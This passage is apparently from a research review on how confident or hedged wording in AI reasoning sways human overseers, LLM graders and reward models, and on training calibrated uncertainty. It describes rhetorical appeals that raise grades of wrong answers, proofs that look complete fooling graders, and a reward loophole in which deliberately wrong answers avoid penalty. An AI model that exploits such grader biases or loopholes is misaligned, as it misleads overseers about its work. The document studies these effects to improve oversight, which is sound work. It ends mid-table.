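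Readers might report an error whenever a chain seems wrong enough to pass some threshold. A confident tone could raise that threshold for every chain or make only the flawed chains seem less wrong. The table starts from the average rates above and shows what each explanation predicts if the overall rate falls from 47.0 to 40.5 per cent. The first prediction assumes that how wrong a chain seems follows a bell curve.

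| | Flawed chains reported | Clean chains reported | All chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 57.5% | 15.5% | 47.0% |
| Readers are less willing to report anything | 50.2% | 11.5% | 40.5% |
| Readers are worse at spotting flaws | 48.8% | 15.5% | 40.5% |

The two explanations differ by four points in false alarms and by even less in the flaws readers catch. Only about 67 people would have seen a clean chain in each tone, and a study would need more than 1,000 per tone to detect a four-point difference reliably. The experiment would have been too small to answer the question even if the missing figures were available.

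If confident wording only raises readers' threshold for reporting doubts, an overseer could correct for it by telling them to report even slight ones. If it makes flaws harder to notice, that instruction would mostly add false alarms, and it would be better to delete the certainty words before anyone reads the text.

Asking readers to point to the flaw would also help, because someone who is merely suspicious will often pick the wrong step. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), participants choose the step that contains the error, or answer that there is none or that they cannot tell, and the researchers compare their choice with the location of the planted error. The study varies the format of the reasoning, but the same method would work for tone.

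### Crowdworkers and authoritative answers

An earlier study has some evidence that a confident tone makes people more lenient in general. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound uncertain or authoritative. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each response, and the researchers marked a smaller set themselves as a more careful standard. These are the shares of responses marked for two kinds of error, leaving out refusals to answer:

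| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Repetition: crowdworkers | Repetition: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| No instruction on style | 4.3% | 20.3% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 10.5% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest factual errors in the authoritative-sounding responses, where the researchers found the most. The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google but, judging by the numbers, many did not check very thoroughly.

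Crowdworkers also marked less repetition in the authoritative responses. An authoritative tone might persuade a reader that a false claim is true, but it gives no reason to think that a repeated sentence appears only once. This suggests that a good overall impression made crowdworkers less inclined to mark faults. However, assertiveness made no significant difference to how often they marked contradictions or irrelevant material.

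The researchers marked 300 responses across five styles, about 60 per style, so the error rates from their own marking are rough. The instructions changed the content of the responses as well as their tone. The uncertain responses tended to be shorter and to contain fewer claims that could be wrong. Park and colleagues' experiment controls for this much better because it used the same reasoning chain in every tone. Crowdworkers also rated assertive responses higher for overall quality, which matters when developers train models on such ratings.

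### What people do when an answer contains a hedge

Hedges can change people's reliance on an answer far more than Park and colleagues' results suggest. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4 per cent of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 per cent after "I am certain it's". There were probably only about 25 responses per phrase, since all the published percentages are multiples of four, but the range is too wide to be chance. People may depend more on the phrasing of a factual answer because they often have no opinion of their own to compare it with.

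Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether hedges also help people reach the right answer. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. For some of these participants, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems"; for others, the hedge was impersonal, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

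Participants who saw first-person hedges agreed with the system less often and answered more questions correctly than those who saw none. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

The gain in accuracy is surprising because the researchers put hedges on right and wrong answers equally often, so a hedge gave no clue about which answers to distrust. If participants had just agreed less with everything, they would have rejected as many extra right answers as wrong ones, and their accuracy would have stayed the same. They must have become better at telling the two apart, probably because the hedges led them to look for other evidence, as an overseer would want.

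Misplaced hedges did more harm in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), where people decided whether to accept a model's turns in a shared task. When the researchers hedged all 36 wrong turns and no others, acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59 to 34 per cent, while acceptance of the right turns did not change significantly.

The researchers also tried adding hedges wherever the model's own uncertainty was high, and 69 per cent of the hedged turns were wrong. Acceptance fell from 57 to 41 per cent on hedged wrong turns, but from 87 to 49 per cent on hedged right ones. On wrong turns with no hedge, it rose from 56 to 62 per cent. These differences from the condition without hedges were not statistically significant, but the pattern is what one would expect if people reacted to the hedge without checking the content. Hedges help such readers only if the model puts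 them in the right places, and earlier results on internal confidence suggest that models often don't.

### Signs of doubt can reduce checking too

Few experiments record whether people check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) did so while testing different ways of displaying a model's uncertainty. Displaying it for individual relations within an answer made people click fewer links and run fewer web searches, and they said they relied on the AI more. Displaying it for individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often but didn't help them detect errors. People became less confident in their own final answers only when uncertainty was displayed for the whole answer or for relations.

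People may have relied on the display instead of checking, assuming the AI had already identified anything doubtful. The same could happen with hedges in a reasoning trace. A reader who sees three steps marked "perhaps" may check only those three, although a model can also make errors in steps without hedges.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people's confidence in their own decisions was about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high, compared with 5.6 when it was not. Easier questions may explain some of that gap, since both the AI and the person had good reason to be sure of their answers.

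Tone is only one reason people accept faulty AI output. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), programmers judged statements about what must be true after a piece of code has run. They recognised 73.9 per cent of the correct statements but only 49.0 per cent of the incorrect ones, and were no less confident when they were wrong. The study did not vary tone. The researchers suggest that programmers may be inclined to accept AI-written statements, or that disproving a logical statement is harder than confirming it.

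### The same question put to a model

Park and colleagues also tested whether a language model could find the planted flaws. They first asked it the question the human readers had answered, then gave it definitions of the three kinds of flaw, and finally told it to look specifically for missing premises.

| Reader and instructions | False alarms on clean chains | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Hallucinations caught |
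|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, general question | 15.5% | 39.4% | 69.0% | about 65% |
| Model, general question | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Model, with definitions | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Model, told to look for missing premises | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Omissions were the hardest flaw for the model to catch too. With the general question, it flagged 31 per cent of chains with omissions and 20 per cent of clean ones, so its answer barely indicated whether a chain had an omission. With the definitions, it caught more than twice as many omissions and raised no more false alarms.

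When told to look for missing premises, the model caught a few more omissions but also flagged many more clean chains. In a set of 1,000 chains, 100 with omissions and 900 clean, the model given definitions would flag 259, including 79 with omissions. The model told to look for missing premises would flag 540, including 90 with omissions. An overseer would have to read 281 more chains to find 11 more omissions.

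The model's scores with definitions may overstate how well it would catch naturally occurring errors, because Park and colleagues used a model to confirm that each planted flaw was detectable and redid the ones that failed. They also gave the definitions only to the model. Human readers might have caught more omissions too if they had been told what an omission was.

### Omissions and certainty words in ordinary outputs

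Park and colleagues argue that models often leave out steps and often sound sure, and that the combination leads people to trust them too much. Their evidence for how often models do either is weak.

The first version of the paper used a model to classify reasoning about 200 situations from each of six models. Omissions appeared in 36 to 42 per cent of the chains from proprietary models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the revised version, which used newer models, the figures were 56 to 68 per cent. But in a separate test in the revision, the classifier found errors of any kind in only 23 per cent of chains from GPT-5.2, one of the newer models. That test reportedly used 50 chains per prompt, and no whole number of chains out of 50 comes to 23 per cent.

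Even the lower figure may be mostly false alarms, because the classifier also flagged 20 per cent of the clean chains in the experiment. The ranking of errors is somewhat better supported, because people who classified 300 outputs by hand in the first version also found that omissions were the most common flaw.

The first version reports certainty words in 23 to 36 per cent of outputs, depending on the model, and hedges in 4 to 9 per cent. However, two of the three prompts behind these figures included a request for the model to state how certain it was. Without that request, models might use certainty words much less often.

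Park and colleagues counted omissions and certainty words separately, so the counts do not show whether the two occur in the same output or at the same step. If 40 per cent of outputs had an omission, 30 per cent had a certainty word, and the two were unrelated, 12 per cent would have both, often in different sentences. In the experiment with human readers, GPT-4 changed the tone of whole chains of reasoning. The results therefore show how readers respond to a confident passage with something missing, but not how they respond when a single "clearly" replaces the missing step.

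## Do automated graders favour confident phrasing?

Automated graders, which are language models, penalise hedges but mostly don't reward certainty words. They are often less likely to accept a right answer when it is hedged. Adding "I am confident that" to a wrong answer also usually made them slightly less likely to accept it. Confident answers therefore have an advantage mainly over hedged ones, and plain answers do best.

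Automated graders also pass proofs with missing arguments, but this fault seems largely separate from favouring confident phrasing. A grader that misses a gap will pass the proof whether or not it contains the word "clearly".

### The same answers in three tones

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced the main test, a benchmark called EMBER. It starts with 2,000 answers to factual questions, written by GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing, which people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o made two versions of each answer, one with a certainty phrase such as "I am confident that" and one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure". The phrases came from the 20 certainty phrases and 20 hedges that recent models used most. Five models graded every version as correct or incorrect, using a reference answer.

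These are the shares of GPT-4's answers that each grader accepted:

| Grader | Right, certain | Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, certain | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 90.1% | 95.0% | 47.8% | 38.4% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.4% | 94.8% | 91.8% | 26.3% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.9% | 82.6% | 77.4% | 8.9% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
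| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 92.7% | 73.7% | 16.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Hedging reduced acceptance of right answers the most. Llama-3-8B accepted nearly all the right answers when they were plain but fewer than half when they were hedged. Hedging lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate by 19 points and Llama-3-70B's by only three, while GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more hedged answers than plain ones.

Certainty words did not generally make graders more likely to accept wrong answers. Four of the five graders accepted fewer wrong answers with these words, and GPT-4-turbo's rate barely changed. Llama-3-8B switched from accepting to rejecting 24 of the 156 wrong answers and switched the other way on only one, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance. On New Bing's wrong answers, three graders became stricter and two became more lenient, by about one point each.

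Graders also accepted fewer right answers when certainty words were added, which suggests that the words made them stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The bell-curve model from the previous section can separate these two effects when applied to a grader's threshold for accepting an answer. Llama-3-8B's acceptance rates put right answers 1.57 standard deviations above wrong ones in the plain versions and 1.58 in the versions with certainty words, so the words seem to have raised its threshold without changing its ability to tell right from wrong. With hedges, the distance fell to 1.08, so the grader became both stricter and worse at telling them apart. GPT-4o shows the same pattern, with distances of 2.37 for plain versions, 2.32 with certainty words and 1.84 with hedges.

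Some of the graders' reaction may be reasonable. One of the benchmark's hedged answers begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a grader could fairly withhold credit for not committing to an answer. One of its confident answers reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", which a grader might mark down as bad writing. The phrases also express confidence in a short factual answer, whereas "clearly" in a proof can stand in for a step of the argument.

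### Right and wrong answers side by side

Another part of EMBER shows how confident text can gain by comparison. The graders saw a right and a wrong response to each of 823 instructions, without a reference answer, and had to choose the right one. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. These are the shares of correct choices for the weakest and strongest graders:

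| Right response | Wrong response | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Hedged | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Plain | Certain | 84.1% | 95.1% |
| Plain | Plain | 77.0% | 93.3% |
| Certain | Plain | 67.4% | 90.9% |
| Hedged | Certain | 52.2% | 90.3% |
| Hedged | Plain | 46.8% | 88.3% |

All five graders did worst when the right response was hedged and the wrong one was stated plainly. So a wrong response did better against a hedged right one when it was stated plainly than when it used certainty words.

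Tone mattered more when the researchers compared two real models. With Llama-3-70B as the grader, responses from a stronger GPT model beat those from a weaker one 58.6 per cent of the time, but only 22.8 per cent of the time after the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's responses. The same grader lost only three points on hedged factual answers, where it had a reference answer. Without one, and with both responses often perhaps acceptable, tone could decide close calls. Choosing the less hedged of two right answers is not obviously a mistake, so the drop in win rate does not show how often a worse answer won.

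Tone hardly affected the human graders. Nine people graded 100 of the factual answers, three people for each tone, and were right 87.3 per cent of the time on both the plain and the certain versions and 87.0 per cent on the hedged ones. They had the right answer in front of them and only had to compare, which may explain why they differed from the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study, who marked fewer errors in authoritative text. With about 300 judgements per tone, the nine-person test could have missed a difference of roughly five points, but it would probably have detected one as large as the drop of about ten points in GPT-4o's overall accuracy when the answers were hedged.

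### Reward models

Developers often train language models using a reward model, which gives each response a single score, so a reward model that penalises hedges can affect how other models learn to write. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them among the best available. They took questions from four benchmarks and introduced some answers with "The answer is" and others with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

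They argue that a reward model able to answer the question should rank the versions in this order: right and direct, right but hedged, wrong but hedged, wrong and direct. The models did not follow this order. Their accuracy at choosing a right answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 points when only the right answer was hedged. Between two versions of the same wrong answer, they usually scored the direct one higher. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and benchmark was a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored the hedged version higher 63 per cent of the time on one benchmark.

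The oldest reward model had the smallest penalty, 9.4 points, but its scores imply that it chose the right answer only about half the time even without hedges, so it had little accuracy to lose. The model that led a public ranking of reward models had a penalty of 27.1 points.

Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty by editing the reward models' hidden states. They averaged the hidden states for hedged answers and for direct ones, and took the direction from one average to the other, written as a vector p of length 1. Before the model scored a response with hidden state h, they replaced h with

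h′ = h − (p · h)p.

The product p · h measures how far h lies along the hedging direction. For example, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the product is 3 and h′ is (0, 4), so the part of the state along p is removed and the rest remains. After this change, the penalties ranged from −3.6 to 1.8 points. Average accuracy on a broad benchmark stayed at 70.1 per cent, which suggests the models had been reacting largely to the phrase itself rather than to a weakness they had found in the answer.

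*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work by Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models gave the same response a higher score when it was followed by a higher numerical confidence rating. This is a more direct advantage for confident text than anything in EMBER, but a grader can isolate a confidence rating more easily than an adverb in the middle of an argument.

### Are stronger graders less biased?

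On one test, much less. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, started with pairs of responses that people had compared. A model rewrote each pair to make the worse response sound more assertive and the better one less so, and to change as little else as possible. The researchers then counted how many of a grader's correct verdicts became wrong. These are some of the results:

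| Grader | Type | Correct verdicts that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | General model | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General model | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General model | 11.6% |
| o4-mini | General model | 10.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General model | 5.9% |
| Prometheus-7B | Trained as a grader | 68.4% |
| Skywork-Reward 8B, version 0.2 | Reward model | 21.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (Llama) | Reward model | 6.3% |

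The test may make the stronger graders look more reliable than they are. To check that the rewriting had not changed which response was better, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each new pair, and kept only the 351 of 500 pairs on which it agreed with the original human preference. This filter would have removed any pair whose tone misled Gemini, and such pairs might have misled other strong models too. The test also changed both responses at once, so it does not show whether the graders rewarded assertiveness or penalised its absence. EMBER suggests that the penalty matters more.

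The size of the bias also depends heavily on the test, as the results for Skywork-Reward-V2 show. Only 6.3 per cent of its correct verdicts changed in this test, but the same top-ranked model lost 27.1 points in Fein and colleagues' experiment. That experiment used short answers in which an explicit statement of doubt made up much of the text, whereas this test spread the changes in tone through longer responses with more content to judge. A developer who had run only one of these tests could have reached the wrong conclusion about the model.

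Newer graders show less of some other biases, but not all. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave the same tests to two graders from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the older graders, swapping the order of two answers changed 37 and 21 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the same prompt did. For the newer ones, the figure was at most six. Yet the newer graders reacted as strongly as the older ones when one of the answers had a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that more accurate graders were less sensitive to order and padding but still far from immune.

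An emotional tone differs from a confident one, and Lukassen and colleagues note that the emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of confident and hedged wording for the newest graders. The improvement up to 2025 suggests that their bias may be smaller, but the results for emotional tone make this worth checking.

### Appeals to the grader

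Writers can also try to persuade a grader without making the argument sound more or less certain. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added seven kinds of rhetorical appeal to wrong solutions of mathematics problems, including appeals to authority, to sympathy and to consistency with the grader's past decisions. They did not test words such as "clearly". Across 14 graders and six sets of problems, the appeals raised scores by up to 8 per cent. Appeals to consistency had the largest average effect, but that average counts only the cases in which the score rose. Some appeals lowered scores, as they did with GPT-4o on all six sets when a solution claimed that most people agreed with it. Larger models were not reliably harder to persuade.

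In the case with the 8 per cent rise, GPT-3.5-turbo gave wrong solutions an average of 3.88 out of 5 before any persuasion and 4.19 after it. Some of those solutions probably deserved partial credit, since a single arithmetic slip can make an otherwise sound solution wrong. Even so, the high score before persuasion is a bigger problem than the 0.3 points that persuasion added.

A grader can also find the right evidence and still defer to someone else. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two graders checked whether a program had moved a database correctly, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also seen a false note from a supposed expert, and it marked the program as failed despite the evidence. A better search for errors would not have helped, because that grader had not missed anything.

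### Proofs that look complete

With proofs, graders more often miss errors. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts score 435 AI-written proofs of competition problems on a scale from 0 to 7. They built an automated grader, ProofGrader, which uses OpenAI's o3 to grade each proof five times against a reference solution and a marking scheme, then takes the median. Its scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.93 points. It scored 10.8 per cent of the proofs more than one point too high and 12.2 per cent more than one point too low.

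The researchers examined 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs were off by two points or more. The grader gave some proofs too much credit because they looked complete, with sections and lemmas that matched the marking scheme, although their central claim was false. It gave others too much credit for using sophisticated methods. In one of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro built an elaborate argument about paths but never verified that the paths do not cross, a step the proof depended on.

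ProofGrader also treated fatal gaps as minor omissions. In one proof, DeepSeek-R1's whole method depended on the claim that a certain quantity is never negative, but this claim has simple counterexamples. ProofGrader tended to treat such false claims as true statements that needed more justification, and gave partial credit.

ProofGrader was also sometimes too strict. It required reasons for trivial steps, or treated everything after a mislabelled point as invalid. It could give a correct proof a score near zero because the model had first tried and abandoned a wrong approach, so a model that left out its false start would have scored better.

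With better information about the problem, o3 missed fewer gaps. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, it overscored weak proofs by an average of 1.7 points. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs whose scores changed most when o3 had these materials, each by at least four points. Four-fifths were polished proofs with basic logical errors. One proof, with its wording unchanged, received 7 points as "essentially correct" without the materials and 1 point with them, because o3 then found that a key inequality could fail. Definitions of possible flaws also helped the model that looked for omissions in moral reasoning.

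Stronger models overscored proofs by less. Without either document, GPT-4o gave proofs an average of 2.6 points too many, compared with 0.9 for o3. But o3 still gave proofs 1.4 points too many on problems it could not solve well itself, and an overseer is most likely to need help with hard problems.

### Did the word sway the grader, or did it miss the gap?

Zhou, Huang and colleagues distinguish judgement bias, in which something irrelevant to quality changes the verdict, from judgement error, in which the grader misjudges the quality itself. The two can produce the same wrong score. To separate them, a researcher needs four versions of each proof: complete or with a gap, and with or without "clearly" at the step in question. Here are invented acceptance rates for three graders:

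| Grader | Complete, plain | Complete, "clearly" | Gap, plain | Gap, "clearly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the tone | 85% | 95% | 20% | 40% |
| Misses gaps | 95% | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| Misses gaps marked "clearly" | 95% | 95% | 20% | 70% |

Testing only on proofs that say "clearly" can't distinguish the second and third graders, but they need different remedies. Deleting the word would fix the third grader but not the second, which needs a marking scheme or a stronger model. The first grader gives extra credit for the word in both sound and faulty proofs, so deleting it would make that grader stricter with both.

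EMBER includes right and wrong factual answers, each phrased both plainly and with certainty. GPT-4o accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were plain and 16.7 per cent when they sounded certain, so deleting the certainty words would not have helped it catch more errors. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on proofs. Ma and colleagues' collection would suit this test because experts have already scored its proofs. A researcher could select proofs with a known gap, repair the gap in one copy of each, and have a grader score both copies with and without "clearly".

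## Can training make confidence words more informative?

Training can make a model's expressions of doubt a much better guide to which of its answers are wrong, at least for short factual questions. Most of the evidence comes from small models, and some of the methods produce numbers or special markers instead of ordinary words. All of the methods rely on signals about whole answers. Nobody appears to have trained a model to use different wording for steps it has verified and steps it has only asserted.

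Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof, and a wrong answer gets 0 whether or not the model sounded sure, so this reward doesn't favour accurate reports of doubt.

### Hedges that match the model's own disagreement

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) built training data from a model's own answers. They asked the model each of 5,654 factual questions ten times. For each answer, they estimated the share of the other nine that were consistent with it, and turned this share into one of nine phrases, from "impossible" to "certain". If six of the other nine answers agree that Woody Allen directed a film, the share is 0.67 and the training answer becomes "It is likely that Woody Allen directed it." They then fine-tuned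 the model on the rewritten answers.

The scale comes from a review of how people interpret such phrases, and models don't always follow it. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) found that, on one set of science questions, GPT-4o's "I think" corresponded to a higher probability (0.710) than its "I'm confident" (0.645).

Eikema and colleagues scored the results with a measure from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024). The measure averages the faithfulness score F described earlier so that every level of confidence counts equally. For OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.78. Instructing the model to express uncertainty raised it only to 0.58.

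The trained model's phrases must track its confidence to some extent, because shuffling them at random among the answers would give a score of only about 0.63. The phrases varied widely, from "impossible" on 34 per cent of answers to "certain" on 2 per cent, so the gain did not come merely from adopting a half-sure tone throughout, which would score about 0.75. A different set of phrases, running from "highly improbable" to "definite", worked about as well. The same method could presumably give "clearly" a fixed meaning.

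Accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 3.3 percentage points on three sets of questions. The answers can also read oddly. More than half of the answers to the original set included "impossible" or "almost impossible", as in "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." A low share means that the model rarely repeats an answer, which doesn't make the answer impossible.

The method also uses no information about which answers are right. A model that always wrongly infers that 12 divides n when 12 divides n² would learn to call the step certain. In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) instead chose phrases according to how often answers at a similar level of confidence were right. This would produce less confident phrases wherever a model is often sure and wrong, but it requires questions with known answers.

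### A reward that favours honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. Their reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared part is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. Suppose an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Cost if right | Cost if wrong | Average cost |
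|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

If a model has a 0.6 chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, while stating 1.0 gives 0.40. For any chance p of being right and stated confidence q, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so the average penalty is lowest when the model states its true chance of being right. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

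If the reward were only the squared penalty, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that was sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Adding c closes this loophole. An honest model then earns p² on average, so the answer above earns 0.36 and the deliberately wrong one earns 0. Some other proper scoring rules would leave the loophole open. With a logarithmic penalty, the honest 0.6 answer would earn about −0.07 on average, which is less than the 0 for the deliberately wrong answer.

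Damani and colleagues used a new reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. The model needed two of the paragraphs to answer, but one or both could be missing, so it had to judge whether it had enough information. After reasoning, it gave an answer, a written analysis of its uncertainty and a numerical confidence rating. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points, compared with 37 for a version trained with the ordinary reward, which depended only on getting answers right. Accuracy was about the same with the new and ordinary rewards (62 and 63 per cent), but the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.69 with the new reward and 0.50 with the ordinary one.

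In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the same reward, which multiplies out to 2q − q² for right answers and −q² for wrong ones. The share of the model's wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 89 per cent before training to 4 per cent afterwards.

These rewards depend only on the number, so a "clearly" or "perhaps" in the reasoning could stay as uninformative as before. The written analysis seems to improve the number, because the gap grew from 3 to 9 points when Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip it. But a separate classifier, trained on whether the ordinary version's answers were right, came close on these questions, with a gap of 7 points. It was better at ranking answers to mathematics problems, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. An overseer who can run a second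 model and only wants a warning about wrong answers may not need the first model to express any doubt.

### Adding doubt from inside the model

Researchers can change how much doubt a model expresses without retraining it. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' hidden states that controls this. They extracted it much as Fein and colleagues did with reward models, by comparing the questions a model answered most hesitantly with those it answered most confidently. Adding the direction while the model wrote made its answers more hesitant, and subtracting it made them less hesitant.

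To decide how much of the direction to add, the researchers asked each question several times and measured semantic entropy, or how much the answers differed in meaning. They put semantic entropy and the doubt in the wording on a scale from 0 to 1, and added the direction in proportion to how far the doubt fell below the entropy. If the entropy was 0.8 and the doubt was 0.3, the amount was 0.5. If the wording already expressed enough doubt, they added nothing.

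Across four models and three sets of questions, the rate of confident wrong answers fell by about 30 per cent on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, confident wrong answers fell from 32.4 to 22.3 per cent of responses, right answers fell from 48.5 to 46.4 per cent, and refusals to answer rose from 19.1 to 27.9 per cent. About two-thirds of the drop in confident wrong answers came from the increase in refusals, and only a third from wrong answers that the model now hedged.

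Part of the effect was also unrelated to doubt. On one set of questions, pushing the hidden states in a random direction cut Llama's confident errors from 23.3 to 20.1 per cent, while the doubt direction cut them to 19.0. The doubt direction had a much larger advantage on the other two sets. Like the method of Eikema and colleagues, this one depends on disagreement between answers, so it adds little or no doubt to errors the model makes every time.

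### Marking doubt during the reasoning

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to signal doubt before it reached an answer. It could insert a special "uncertain" marker anywhere in its response, and its reward depended on the marker and the final answer:

| Final answer | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong | −2 | 0 |

A response also lost half a point for each marker after the second, up to two points. If the chance of a right answer is p, a response without a marker scores 5p − 2(1 − p) = 7p − 2 on average, and a response with one scores 3.5p. A marker therefore raises the average score only when p is below 4/7, or about 57 per cent. An earlier version of the reward gave only 1 point for a right answer with a marker and took away 1 point for a wrong answer without one, so a marker raised the average score only when p was below 20 per cent.

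These are the results on 1,100 questions that the researchers had kept out of training:

| | Accuracy | Wrong answers with a marker | Right answers with a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only, no training | 29.7% | 39.3% | 8.1% |
| Trained, break-even at 20% | 48.7% | 61.2% | 16.0% |
| Trained, break-even at 57% | 46.6% | 76.0% | 35.7% |

With the final reward, markers flagged more of the errors but also appeared in over a third of the right answers. Markers separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better with the earlier reward. A developer choosing between the two rewards would have to decide how many needless checks are worth making to catch one more error.

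Neither reward depends on where the marker appears, so the model gets the same reward for marking a sound step as for marking the faulty step in the same response. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model learned to mark high-risk steps. The first marker did appear at many different points in the response, and a probe of the hidden states around it predicted whether the final answer was wrong, with an AUROC of about 0.74. Neither finding shows that the marked step was the faulty one.

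Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, reward features of the reasoning, but not confidence words. Their reward has three equal parts: a correct answer, an explanation that accounts for the evidence in the question, and reasoning that runs from the evidence to the explanation. They left expressions of uncertainty out of the reward because a model could earn it with needless hedging, but they did count them and found that they rose from 0.87 to 1.37 per trace. They interpret the rise as the model learning to acknowledge uncertainty. However, they did not check whether the expressions fell on doubtful steps, and longer traces would contain more of them anyway.

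### Do the gains survive a change of task?

They do when the new questions resemble the old ones:

| Method | Familiar questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges matched to repeated answers (Eikema and colleagues) | Faithfulness of 0.78 | 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets |
| Scoring rule, trained on factual questions (Damani and colleagues) | Gap of 3 points | 21 points on average |
| Scoring rule, trained on mathematics (Damani and colleagues) | Gap of 10 points | 25 points on average |
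| Doubt direction (Ji and colleagues) | Confident errors of 26.2% and 21.6% on two sets | 26.2% and 22.4% with a direction taken from a third set |

In the hardest test, Damani and colleagues trained their first model on factual questions and tested it on others, including mathematics and graduate-level science. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy was seven times as large on these unfamiliar questions, though still less than half the 46-point gap of the model trained with the ordinary reward. Its confidences in contradictory answers also added up to more than 1, so they could not all be right.

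Guo and colleagues tried their marker on six sets of factual questions. They report that 58.7 per cent of wrong answers came with a marker, but this figure and the 10.2 per cent for right answers add up to the overall rate of marked responses, so both must be shares of all responses. From the reported accuracy, I estimate that the marker appeared in about 82 per cent of wrong answers and 36 per cent of right ones, much as it did on the held-out questions.

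On the hardest set, where the model was right only 7 per cent of the time, it put a marker in 95 per cent of its responses. That is sensible given the reward, but it barely helps a reader find the few right answers.

Apart from the mathematics and science questions, these tests used factual questions with short answers. None used long proofs, where most unverified steps would be.

### What a step-level version would need

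To teach a model to use "clearly" only for steps it has verified, or to write "I have not checked this" beside the others, developers would need a label for every step. The label would have to record whether the text contains the argument that the step needs. Labels that record something else can miss the problem, as these steps from earlier examples show:

| Step | Is it true? | Is the final conclusion right? | Is the argument in the text? |
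|---|---|---|---|
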